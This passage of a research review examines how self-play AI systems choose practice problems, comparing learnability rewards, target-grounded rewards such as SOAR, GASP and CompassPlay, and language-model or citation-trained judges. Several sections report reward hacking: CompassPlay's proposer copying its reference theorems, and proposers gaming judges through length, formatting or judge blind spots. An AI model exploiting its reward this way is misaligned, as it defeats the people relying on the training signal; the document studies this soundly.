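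The study attributes the narrowing of topics to AI-assisted research moving towards the areas with the most data, so that it tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. People chose all of these problems without a learnability reward, so the study suggests that scientists themselves drift towards work that suits the available tools. They may do the same when they choose problems for an AI system. The comparison isn't an experiment, so scientists who adopt AI may already differ from those who don't. The narrowing is also small, and a narrower range of topics isn't necessarily less important.

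### The missing comparison

No published experiment has compared open problems chosen by learnability with those chosen by experts. Bloom's 68 conjectures could be the expert-chosen set. A researcher could use predicted solve rates to choose another 68 from the rest of Bloom's website, and give the same system the same budget for both sets. Mathematicians who didn't know which set a problem came from could then grade the answers. A third set, drawn at random, would show whether learnability selects less important problems than random selection does.

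## Rewarding progress on target problems

A developer who already knows which problems matter can choose them as targets in advance and reward the proposer when its problems bring the solver closer to solving them, instead of hoping that learnable practice leads there. This grounded reward measures importance in the sense of usefulness for a stated goal. The most direct way to compute it is to train a solver on the proposed problems and see whether it gets better at the targets.

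### Training a copy of the solver to find out

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that does this. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, 128 attempts at each problem in two collections of competition mathematics, MATH and HARP. The targets were the problems it failed every time, 719 from MATH and 1,428 from HARP. Half of the targets could influence the proposer's reward, and the other half were kept for testing.

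The proposer and the solver both start as copies of this model. An outer loop trains the proposer, and each round of it contains an inner loop that trains copies of the solver:

1. The proposer writes 256 problems with answers, and the system splits them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 target problems. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before training.
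4. The training algorithm makes problems like those in the better sets more likely, and the system discards the trained copies.

If the solver solves one of 64 target problems before training and the trained copies solve two on average, the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. Every problem in the set gets that reward, including any that didn't help. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set replaces the solver, and later sets have to improve on that copy.

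The proposer has no access to the targets, and its instructions only name topics such as algebra and number theory. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues also gave it sample questions, which it often copied.

To test the method, they collected the question sets that had led to a new solver, 128 to 256 questions per run. They then trained fresh solvers on those questions and the training half of the targets. The table shows the percentage of test problems a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts.

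| Training material | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Target problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Targets and questions from a proposer trained on learnability | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Targets and SOAR's questions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Targets and 128 human-written questions from the same collection | 21.8 | 8.7 |
| Targets and 6,750 human-written MATH questions | 22.0 | 16.2 |

SOAR's questions gave about 75% of the improvement that the 6,750 human-written ones gave on MATH, and about half on HARP. Training on the targets alone didn't have the same effect even with more compute, reaching only 12.4% on MATH with four times as many attempts per problem. Absolute accuracy is still low, as a solver trained on SOAR's questions got 1.7% of the MATH test problems right on a single attempt.

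The targets were also easier than 128 failed attempts suggest. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and the untrained model solved some of the test problems when it tried again. Most of the reward probably came from targets that the untrained model could already solve occasionally.

The benefit extended to problems that had no part in the reward. On hard problems from a third collection, OlympiadBench, a model trained on that collection's own hard problems scored 6.9%. Adding SOAR's questions to the training raised the score to 10.6% when the target problems came from MATH and 12.0% when they came from HARP. Progress on target problems can therefore serve as a proxy for progress on related problems, at least within competition mathematics.

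### Comparison with a learnability reward

For the learnability row in the table, Sundaram and colleagues changed only the reward, using Absolute Zero's formula averaged over each set. They measured solve rates from 32 attempts, so the expected reward is highest at a solve rate of about 0.11.

They trained three proposers this way. Some produced very effective questions, but one produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. The average on MATH was therefore 14.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. When the researchers sampled 128 new questions from proposers trained on the grounded reward, the average was 19.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. With only three learnability proposers, one failure has a large effect on the average, so the grounded reward's main advantage may be reliability.

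The learnability proposers' questions were also much more alike. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set of questions contains. Sets of 128 questions from the untrained proposer scored 34.9. Sets of the same size from proposers rewarded for progress on MATH and HARP targets scored 32.0 and 34.7, respectively, while those from proposers rewarded for learnability scored 10.8.

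This fits the loss of variety in R-Zero, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to learnability. The baseline had no penalty for repetition, and it rewarded whole sets of questions, which gave the proposer little information about individual ones. The grounded reward may also have preserved variety partly because it is noisy and changed the proposer less. Some solvers trained on the untrained proposer's questions did as well as those trained on SOAR's, which suggests that the model could already write useful questions and that training made it do so more consistently.

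### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR's proposer writes both the questions and the answers, and no program checks the answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet grade the questions that SOAR kept. It judged 64.6% of the questions to be well-posed, meaning complete and solvable, but only 32.8% to have a correct answer. One kept question asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) without saying what f(x) equals, and gives the answer as 2.

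The learnability proposers' answers were correct much more often (55.5%), but their questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and well-posedness matter more than a correct answer. Their results show that practice can help even when most of the answers are wrong, but the evidence about well-posedness is weaker, because the learnability proposers' questions were well-posed almost as often (63.5%). Variety is a more likely explanation for the difference. The researchers didn't retrain with corrected answers, so correct answers might have helped even more.

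SOAR improved without a filter for correct answers, whereas Pu and colleagues found that no reward kept self-play stable in Python without a strict filter on tasks. This may be because SOAR's copies train for only ten steps before the system discards most of them, which gives errors less chance to build up, and because its proposer's reward depends on problems with known answers. Pu and colleagues also call some of their rewards grounded, but they mean that a program checks the answers, not that the solver improves on chosen targets.

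The main disadvantage is that the method needs a lot of compute. Each round involves 16 short training runs, and a full SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 data-centre GPUs, even with such a small model.

### Showing the proposer the target

In *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026), the proposer reads a target problem before it writes anything, but its reward depends only on solve rates and does not measure progress on the target.

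They began with 601 programming-contest problems and the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They dropped every problem that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts before training, at any saved stage of three ordinary reinforcement-learning runs, or after Absolute Zero's self-play. They then trained on the remaining problems and dropped any that became solvable, which left 146 targets.

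For each target, the proposer first writes an easier variant. The system accepts it if the solver's pass rate p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder version of that variant, which needs a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5. It doesn't see the target at this stage, because Jana and colleagues wanted it to raise the difficulty gradually instead of copying the target's surface features. Within the accepted ranges, the rewards are

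- [4p(1 − p)]⁵ for the easier variant, which is highest at p = 0.5,
- 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹ for the harder version, which is highest at p = 0.1.

An easier variant with a pass rate of 0.3 scores 0.42 out of 1, and a harder one with the same pass rate scores 0.31. Valid problems outside the accepted ranges score −0.5.

In one target problem, a man in iron armour walks around a grid and can't leave a cell next to a magnet. The task is to find how many cells he can reach from the best starting point. In the proposer's easier variant, the task is to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze. Its harder version allows diagonal connections and includes unspecified "additional complex patterns of walls". The easier variant is a sensible first step, since both problems are about connected regions. The harder version still leaves out the magnets, so it isn't clearly any closer to the target.

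Jana and colleagues recognise this weakness. They report that the model often borrows a problem's story instead of its underlying idea, and often makes a problem harder by adding constraints. No part of the system checks whether a variant helps solve the target problem.

They tested the trained models on 216 newer problems:

| Training | Solved on a single attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
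| None | 13.55% | 29.68% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.49% | 31.15% |
| GASP | 18.26% | 33.69% |
| Ordinary training on the 601 real problems | 18.91% | 33.10% |
| GASP and the real problems | 19.93% | 34.46% |

With 20 attempts, GASP's lead over Absolute Zero is 2.5 percentage points, or five to six of the 216 test problems. GASP came close to ordinary training on real problems, although its solver practised only on generated ones. But Jana and colleagues picked the best saved model from each of their own runs by its score on the same 216 problems, while for Absolute Zero they used a single published model that its developers had picked using a broader group of benchmarks. This difference in selection may have inflated the gap. GASP also rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, so showing the targets may not account for the whole gain.

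GASP solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once across three runs, although it often failed the same target at the next check. Jana and colleagues point out that Absolute Zero's model solved none of the targets, but this was guaranteed because they had already used that model to filter the list. A new Absolute Zero run might solve a few.

The intermediate step seems to matter more for the targets than for the benchmark. When the proposer went straight to hard variants, the solver got 33.37% of the 216 problems within 20 attempts, almost the same as the full system, but solved only two targets.

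### Estimating progress from gradients

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, rewards each proposed task for its estimated effect on the targets, without training a copy of the solver. Let θ be the solver's parameters and L(θ) its loss on solutions to a set of reference problems. The loss is lower when the solver gives those solutions a higher probability. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a proposed task and its verified solution, and let r be the gradient of L. A small training step on the task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The benefit of the task is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

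U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg).

For a small step, the loss changes almost linearly, so L(θ − ηg) is approximately L(θ) − η(g · r). Substituting this gives

U ≈ η(g · r),

with an error proportional to η². The inner product g · r multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is large when the gradients point in similar directions, but also when either gradient is long. *CompassPlay* divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

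cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (|g| |r|).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference gradient was (3, 4). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 25 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (10, 0) has an inner product of 30 but a cosine of 0.6, so it ranks above the first task by inner product and below it by cosine.

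The derivation supports the inner product, because for a fixed step size the second task lowers the reference loss more. The evidence for the cosine comes from single runs with a related type of gradient, where it led to 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner product.

The solve rate still decides which tasks can earn the cosine reward. The solver must get a task right in some, but not all, of its eight attempts.

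In the coding experiment, the solver trained only on generated programming tasks. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs per method, CompassPlay averaged 58.41% on coding, 1.5 points above the 56.91% with Absolute Zero's reward. On mathematics it averaged 50.37%, 2.65 points above the 47.72% with Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics scores varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.87 for CompassPlay. The coding gain is therefore better established, which is slightly odd because the reference problems were all mathematical.

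Computing the gradients makes self-play use about a third more compute. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for Absolute Zero's reward. When each method had 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay's lead was only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

The paper's own version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, more than ten times as much compute per step as CompassPlay. Its coding accuracy ended at 42.15%, below the original model's 46.63%. That low score is weak evidence about SOAR, because the comparison used a single short run and departed from SOAR's original recipe in five ways. The difference in compute is more reliable, since every SOAR step includes 16 training runs.

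### Why proposers copied the reference

By round 75 of the Lean experiment, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near copies of their starting theorems, called seeds. The reference gradient came from the seed's proof.

A conjecture that copies its seed earns a high reward because the two proofs are almost the same text, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% of the eligible conjectures were identical to their seeds except for names and spacing.

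The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. If a conjecture and its seed share 12 of 20 symbols, J is 0.6 and the factor is 0.4, so a cosine of 0.5 becomes a reward of 0.2. If they share 19 of 20, the factor is 0.05, and even a cosine of 0.99 becomes a reward of only about 0.05.

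Over most of the run, the version with both factors had proved an average of 13.6 more target theorems than the version with the solve-rate reward. The version with only the cosine was 3.1 theorems ahead of the solve-rate version, and the one with only novelty was 7.9 behind. These differences are small among roughly 2,000 theorems, and each version was run only once, but they suggest that alignment with the reference helped once the proposer could no longer copy.

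### People still choose the targets

A grounded reward measures whether practice helps with the targets, not whether the targets are worth solving. It would work just as well with crossword clues as targets, provided that a program could check the answers. Sundaram and colleagues and Jana and colleagues chose their targets because a model had failed to solve them, not because anyone needed the answers. The targets are exercises and contest problems with known solutions.

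Grounded rewards let a small amount of human judgment guide the scoring of many proposals. In the CompassPlay coding experiment, 32 reference problems shaped the reward for about 38,000 proposals. A mathematician could write a list of 20 important conjectures, much like the list Hamming recommended, but couldn't grade 38,000 proposals by hand.

The drawback is that the system gets no reward for a problem that doesn't help with a listed target, even if solving it would open up a new field.

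A grounded reward also favours practice that quickly improves performance on the target problems. If an important problem is five stepping stones away and there are many possible paths, the reward can identify the right first stepping stone only if practising it already measurably improves performance on the target. SOAR measures improvement after ten training steps, so a stepping stone that helps only once the solver has mastered four others would appear useless.

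### Open research problems as targets

None of these experiments used an open research problem, but Sundaram and colleagues suggest doing so in a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. They imagine a model trained on the entire mathematical literature, which may already contain the ingredients of a proof. Training the proposer might then recover the sequence of lemmas that makes the proof learnable.

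SOAR's reward couldn't guide that search as it stands. With a single open conjecture as the target, the solver's accuracy is zero before and after practice, so every set of problems earns the same reward of zero. Even if one set doubled the chance of finding a proof from one in a million to two in a million per attempt, a thousand attempts would have only about a 0.2% chance of including a success. The reward would also first become positive when the solver found a proof, which is too late to guide the search.

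With many open problems as targets, success on one could guide work on the others, but measuring that success would be expensive. In each round of SOAR, 16 trained copies attempt 64 targets, for 1,024 attempts. If each attempt at a research problem cost $100, one round would cost over $100,000, not counting training, and SOAR ran for up to 200 rounds.

CompassPlay avoids those attempts, but it needs a solution to compute the reference gradient, and an open problem has none.

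Putting a stepping stone in the solver's prompt tests it with less compute than training on it. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) have a solver answer an easier question and then attempt the target with that question and answer in its prompt. They score the easier question by how often the solver then succeeds on the target. The best questions raised the success rate by 13% on average across three mathematics benchmarks, and they also helped solvers other than the one used to score them. This score also stays at zero if the solver never succeeds on the target.

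GASP needs only the statement of the target, so developers could apply it to an open problem immediately, as long as a program can check the easier variants. But they could not measure whether those variants were bringing the solution closer.

A grounded reward for an open problem therefore needs some measure of partial progress, which some problems already have. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) trains a model on optimisation problems such as packing circles, where every valid attempt gets a numerical score, so attempts can be ranked even if none is optimal. On a problem about a mathematical inequality, where lower scores are better, an eight-billion-parameter model started at 3.159. Three runs with training averaged 1.521 after 65 steps, compared with 1.549 for 100 steps of search without training.

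*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also trains a model on the single problem to be solved, and reports new best results on almost all the problems attempted. Both methods train on the target problem directly, but the same scores could be used to reward a proposer for useful practice problems. Most conjectures have no such score for partial progress, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

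When an open problem has no score, researchers could substitute theorems from the same field that were proved after the model's training data ended. CompassPlay could use the proofs to compute its gradients, and the solver wouldn't have seen them. SOAR's results on OlympiadBench give some reason to expect that progress on these theorems would carry over to the open problem, but competition problems resemble one another much more than an open conjecture resembles the theorems around it. If the conjecture needs an idea that none of those theorems needed, practice chosen for its effect on them may not help.

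Mathematicians could also plan a proof as a list of lemmas that together imply the conjecture, and reward the proposer for progress on each lemma. This would replace one distant target with several nearer ones, but it depends on a good plan. A system could prove nine of ten lemmas and be no closer to a proof if the tenth is as hard as the original conjecture.

Without a score, a solved related problem or a plan, a person or model has to judge whether an easier problem is likely to help before any success can be measured. The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' Lean system already uses a language model to make this judgment. Jana and colleagues suggest adding a similar judge to GASP, because models can often recognise a good stepping stone more easily than they can write one.

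## Language models as judges of what is interesting

A judge that compares each proposal with a target problem still needs someone to choose the target. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, tried to avoid this by asking a language model which tasks people would find worth learning. They wanted such a judge because, even after a system sets aside everything too easy or too hard for it, endless learnable tasks remain, and many are slight variations on what it already knows. Their example is an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in new patterns and never moves on to other tasks.

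Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean, roughly, worthwhile to learn and sufficiently new. They offer no formula because they think earlier formulas all failed. An agent rewarded for novelty, for instance, can produce many solutions that differ only superficially. Language models have trained on a lot of text in which people describe what interests or bores them, so Zhang and colleagues hoped a model could imitate this judgment without anyone having to define it.

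### Learning progress with a veto

OMNI trains an agent in simulated worlds and chooses its next practice task by learning progress, the recent change in the solve rate, rather than by the solve rate itself. The system tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its solve rate on each task, one that responds quickly and one that lags. Learning progress is the gap between them, after an adjustment that gives more weight to changes at low solve rates. The gap counts in either direction, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. A task with a steady solve rate of one half has almost no learning progress, so the coin-flip question that scores highest under p(1 − p) would score close to zero on this measure.

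The language model then reads a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001. Of two tasks with equal learning progress, the agent would practise the interesting one a thousand times as often as the boring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They labeled 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated these with different numbers, such as collecting three pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table shows the median number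 of tasks the agent learned across ten runs.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and the model's judgment | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20% in the first two worlds, or 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, the agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because an agent that has learned to collect wood can soon collect several pieces.

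The Crafter result is good evidence that choosing tasks by learnability alone wastes practice. It is weaker evidence that language models can judge importance, because the boring tasks were designed to repeat other tasks, and the judge only had to detect the repetition. The judge also handled boring tasks that joined two interesting tasks or renamed one ("gather wood" for "collect wood"), but these are repeats too.

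The kitchen experiment is harder to interpret. The possible tasks are unlimited, so GPT-4 proposed new ones that it predicted would be learnable and interesting, and wrote the code to check them. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult. GPT-4's suggestions included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine, so much of its advantage may have come from choosing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

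### From choosing tasks to inventing them

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to writing whole environments. A language model describes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and then writes code for the world and the reward. The system keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned or failed to learn, and shows the model some similar ones before each proposal.

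Language models judge interest at two stages. The proposer is told to suggest something interesting, and a second check compares the finished task with its closest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing. In one run with robot training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check discarded only one, so most of the selection in that run must have happened in the proposer.

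Faldor and colleagues tested whether the judgments mattered by removing both. The tasks then covered a significantly smaller part of a map that places similar tasks close together. So asking for interesting tasks produced more variety, but because both judgments were removed together, the comparison doesn't show whether the second check helped. It also doesn't show that the extra variety was worth having. Their other measure counts tasks that the system solved and that a language model judged interesting, so it partly relies on the kind of judgment it is meant to test.

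### Open-ended tasks in 2026

Two systems from 2026 apply self-play to requests that no program can grade, such as writing an essay or giving advice. Neither rewards the proposer for proposing worthwhile tasks, although both look like successors to OMNI.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) replace the verifier with a judge, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The judge scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition. This rewards difficulty, but unlike Absolute Zero's reward, it doesn't fall to zero when the solver always fails. The proposer would therefore get close to the maximum reward for a request that nobody could answer well.

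The system uses learnability to choose which tasks the solver trains on, keeping those where the scores of different answers have the highest standard deviation. If the scores were pass or fail, this would be √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of passing. The judge's scores therefore determine which tasks the solver sees, but the system does not score whether anyone would want those tasks answered.

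The judge also learns during self-play, from pairs of answers where the researchers assume in advance which is better. They expect the solver's answer to beat the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. They also expect an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts to beat one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, which preferred the solver's answer 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70 to 80% in later rounds.

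With a four-billion-parameter solver, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When the judge stayed fixed, the solver improved about as much for three rounds and then levelled off, ending at 52.7 on the checkable benchmarks and 16.4 on the open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish. The gains on checkable benchmarks can't come from merely pleasing a judge.

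Chengsong Huang, who also led the work on R-Zero, took the opposite approach and removed the judge. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a request and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the system then calculates how probable the solver finds that same answer with and without it. The proposer's reward is based on

δ = average of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint),

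taken over the tokens, the short pieces of text that make up the answer. If every token had a probability of 0.60 without the hint and 0.57 with it, δ would be about 0.05, which is typical of the examples the system trained on. A large δ means that the hint has moved the solver away from its first answer. The solver then trains to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one.

The aim is to find requests where the solver lacks something the hint supplies. But δ measures the size of the change, not whether the answer improved. A hint to reply in French, for example, would presumably make an English answer much less probable, giving a high δ. The system subtracts penalties for repeated requests and long hints. It trains the solver only on pairs from the lower half of the δ scores, partly because a high score can mean the hint gave away the answer. After two rounds, the average over seven measures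 rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for one model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for another.

The topics of G-Zero's proposed tasks depend mainly on the proposer's instructions, which are to write a challenging request that a real user might make. The instructions include a list of suitable types and limit mathematics to no more than about one request in six. As in the earlier self-play systems, the people who write the prompt decide what counts as a worthwhile task, and the reward adjusts the difficulty. The Guide in the Lean experiment is closer to OMNI in this respect, since it scores the proposed problem itself.

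### Research ideas before and after the work

OMNI's judge only had to recognise repetition in a game, whereas a judge of research has to predict how an idea will turn out before anyone has tried it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows that this is difficult even for human experts.

In an earlier study, natural language processing researchers rated ideas without knowing whether they came from experts or from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel and exciting. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.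 All scores are out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas led on all four measures beforehand but trailed on all of them afterwards. Their scores fell more than the other group's, and this difference is statistically significant on every measure. The reversal is less certain because, with only 43 ideas, the final differences between the groups could be due to chance.

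Excitement is the measure closest to importance, since reviewers rated it by whether the work would change the field. For the AI's ideas, the correlation between excitement before and after the work was done was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to do slightly worse, though with 24 ideas this could be chance. For the human ideas, the correlation was 0.21. The early ratings were therefore little help in predicting which ideas would look exciting once somebody had done the work.

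Part of the reason is that reviewers of a proposal had to imagine the results. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few proposal reviewers had mentioned.

All of these raters were people, so the study doesn't measure how well a language model would have done. A model might conceivably do better because it has read far more papers than any reviewer. But a model trained to match experts' opinions of proposals would learn to reproduce the kind of ratings that predicted little in this study. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and other fields may be more predictable.

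Models also appear to weigh proposals and papers differently from experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding by Shin and colleagues that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. It also cites Bavaresco and colleagues, who found that the quality of model judges varies so much between tasks that researchers need to check them against human ratings each time. We therefore can't assume that a judge that did well in Crafter will do well on conjectures or grant proposals.

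### How judges go wrong

A judge can mistake an impressive proposal for an important one. One of the AI's ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", excited reviewers largely because it promised to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's output. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody could tell whether the output had improved. Another of the AI's ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist. A proposer can promise an ambitious experiment without having to run it, so a judge that sees only the proposal will tend to overrate it. Expensive human studies explain only a small part of Si and colleagues' result, though, because leaving out the six ideas whose human studies were dropped didn't change their conclusions.

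Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of worthless tasks. If their errors are independent, all three will accept the same worthless task only 0.1% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 10%. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between. One model's repeated attempts at a question can also agree on a wrong answer, as happened in R-Zero. OMNI-EPIC has a related weakness, because language models propose the tasks, filter them and count how many are interesting. If these models all overrate tasks with moving platforms, each new task of that kind will add to the measured progress, whether or not it is interesting.

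A proposer can also learn to get higher scores from its judge without proposing more interesting problems. Zhang and colleagues expected this to happen if a task generator were trained on the judge's verdicts, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They didn't train their generator that way, so their results don't test the prediction. Huang and colleagues give the same risk as a reason for avoiding judges in G-Zero. They describe models that get higher scores from a judge by writing long answers or using particular formatting, but they don't measure the effect.

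CompassPlay's proposer learned to copy its reference theorems, which shows how such exploitation can develop, although its score came from gradients rather than a model's opinion. A judge asked whether a conjecture is deep might similarly reward the vocabulary of deep conjectures, which is much easier to produce than depth. J-Zero's proposer gets more reward when the judge gives low scores, which pushes it toward exploiting a different fault in the judge by proposing requests on which the judge undervalues good answers.

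### Rejecting tasks without ranking them

A judge that can't tell a good problem from a great one may still be useful if it can recognise a worthless one. OMNI uses its judge to veto tasks rather than rank them. Zhang and colleagues compared this judge with an oracle that knew which tasks they had defined as boring, and the agent did almost equally well with either. Si and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because every idea in their study was a serious proposal and the reviewers had to rank reasonable ideas rather than pick out worthless ones.

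Even a rough veto can make a large difference when worthwhile problems are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 learnable problems are worth solving, and that a judge rejects 95% of the worthless ones and one of the 10 good ones. About 50 worthless problems and 9 good ones remain, so a random choice among them finds a good problem about 15% of the time, compared with 1% before. The judge doesn't have to rank anything for this, and learnability can then be used to choose among the remaining problems.

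This is a strong reply for a proposer that produces endless variations, as the Lean proposer did with its long disjunctions. It is less convincing for research, where a worthless problem may not look like a copy of anything. Even Epoch's experts accepted two problems that they later removed from their collection. A judge's mistakes also may not be random. If the one good problem it rejects looks odd because it is unlike anything in the training text, that problem might be the most important of the 10.

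Such mistakes are hard to discover because nobody finds out what a rejected problem would have led to. OMNI's factor of 0.001 leaves a task judged boring a small chance of selection, whereas OMNI-EPIC discards it. A developer could deliberately have the system work on a few rejected problems to see what they lead to, though some of the work would be wasted.

A veto is also safer when the proposer isn't trained on it. A proposer rewarded for passing will learn to write worthless problems that the judge accepts, and the 5% that pass in the example could become most of what it writes. Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings during training and using them to correct the judge. That is feasible for games, where a person can quickly see that a task is dull. In research, the useful ratings come after the work is done, and Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of researchers'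 time to get them for 43 ideas. They suggest training models to predict results from published papers, which would at least use existing work.

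## Citations as a training signal for scientific judgment

Expert ratings of finished research are expensive to collect, but citations already record how researchers responded to millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a language model to recognise influential papers, then used that model to reward a second one for the research ideas it proposed. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and they measure impact by citations, so importance here means influence on later research.

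### A judge trained on pairs of papers

A raw citation count depends heavily on a paper's age and field, so Tong and colleagues paired arXiv preprints from the same narrow category that appeared at about the same time. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations doesn't qualify, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count. The revised version of their work, first posted in March 2026, has 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

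The model, called Scientific Judge, takes the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. GRPO then updates the model, as in R-Zero.

For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. They showed the model each pair in both orders and gave it credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, a difference of about 11 pairs in 1,000 that could be chance. The gain from training is much clearer, and a four-billion-parameter model improved even more, from 58.1% to 77.3%.

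### Newer papers, other fields and other measures

The 30B model also improved on every other test that Tong and colleagues report for it:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Main test, trained on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
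| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers appeared after the training papers, the last of which are from 2024. The original model might still have read about some of the 2025 papers, but accuracy rose by a similar amount on those published after its release, from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge wasn't just remembering which papers had become famous. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, about seven to nineteen months after they appeared. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early citations to new papers, but not whether it recognises work that becomes influential ten years later.

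Training on one field also helped with others. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on computer science scored 81.8% across all fields, about the same as when it was trained on every field (81.5%). Tong and colleagues take this kind of transfer as evidence that fields share patterns of scientific value. The transfer would also occur if the judge had learned which kinds of abstract attract citations in any field, such as those that cover a broad topic or present a widely usable tool.

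Reviewers' ratings measure quality more directly than citations do, but the peer-review test used only the best- and worst-rated tenth of submissions to a machine-learning conference. It also left out papers on which reviewers disagreed or were unsure. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, roughly the gap between an outstanding paper and a very poor one. The test therefore shows that the judge can screen out bad papers, but it doesn't show whether the judge can rank good ones.

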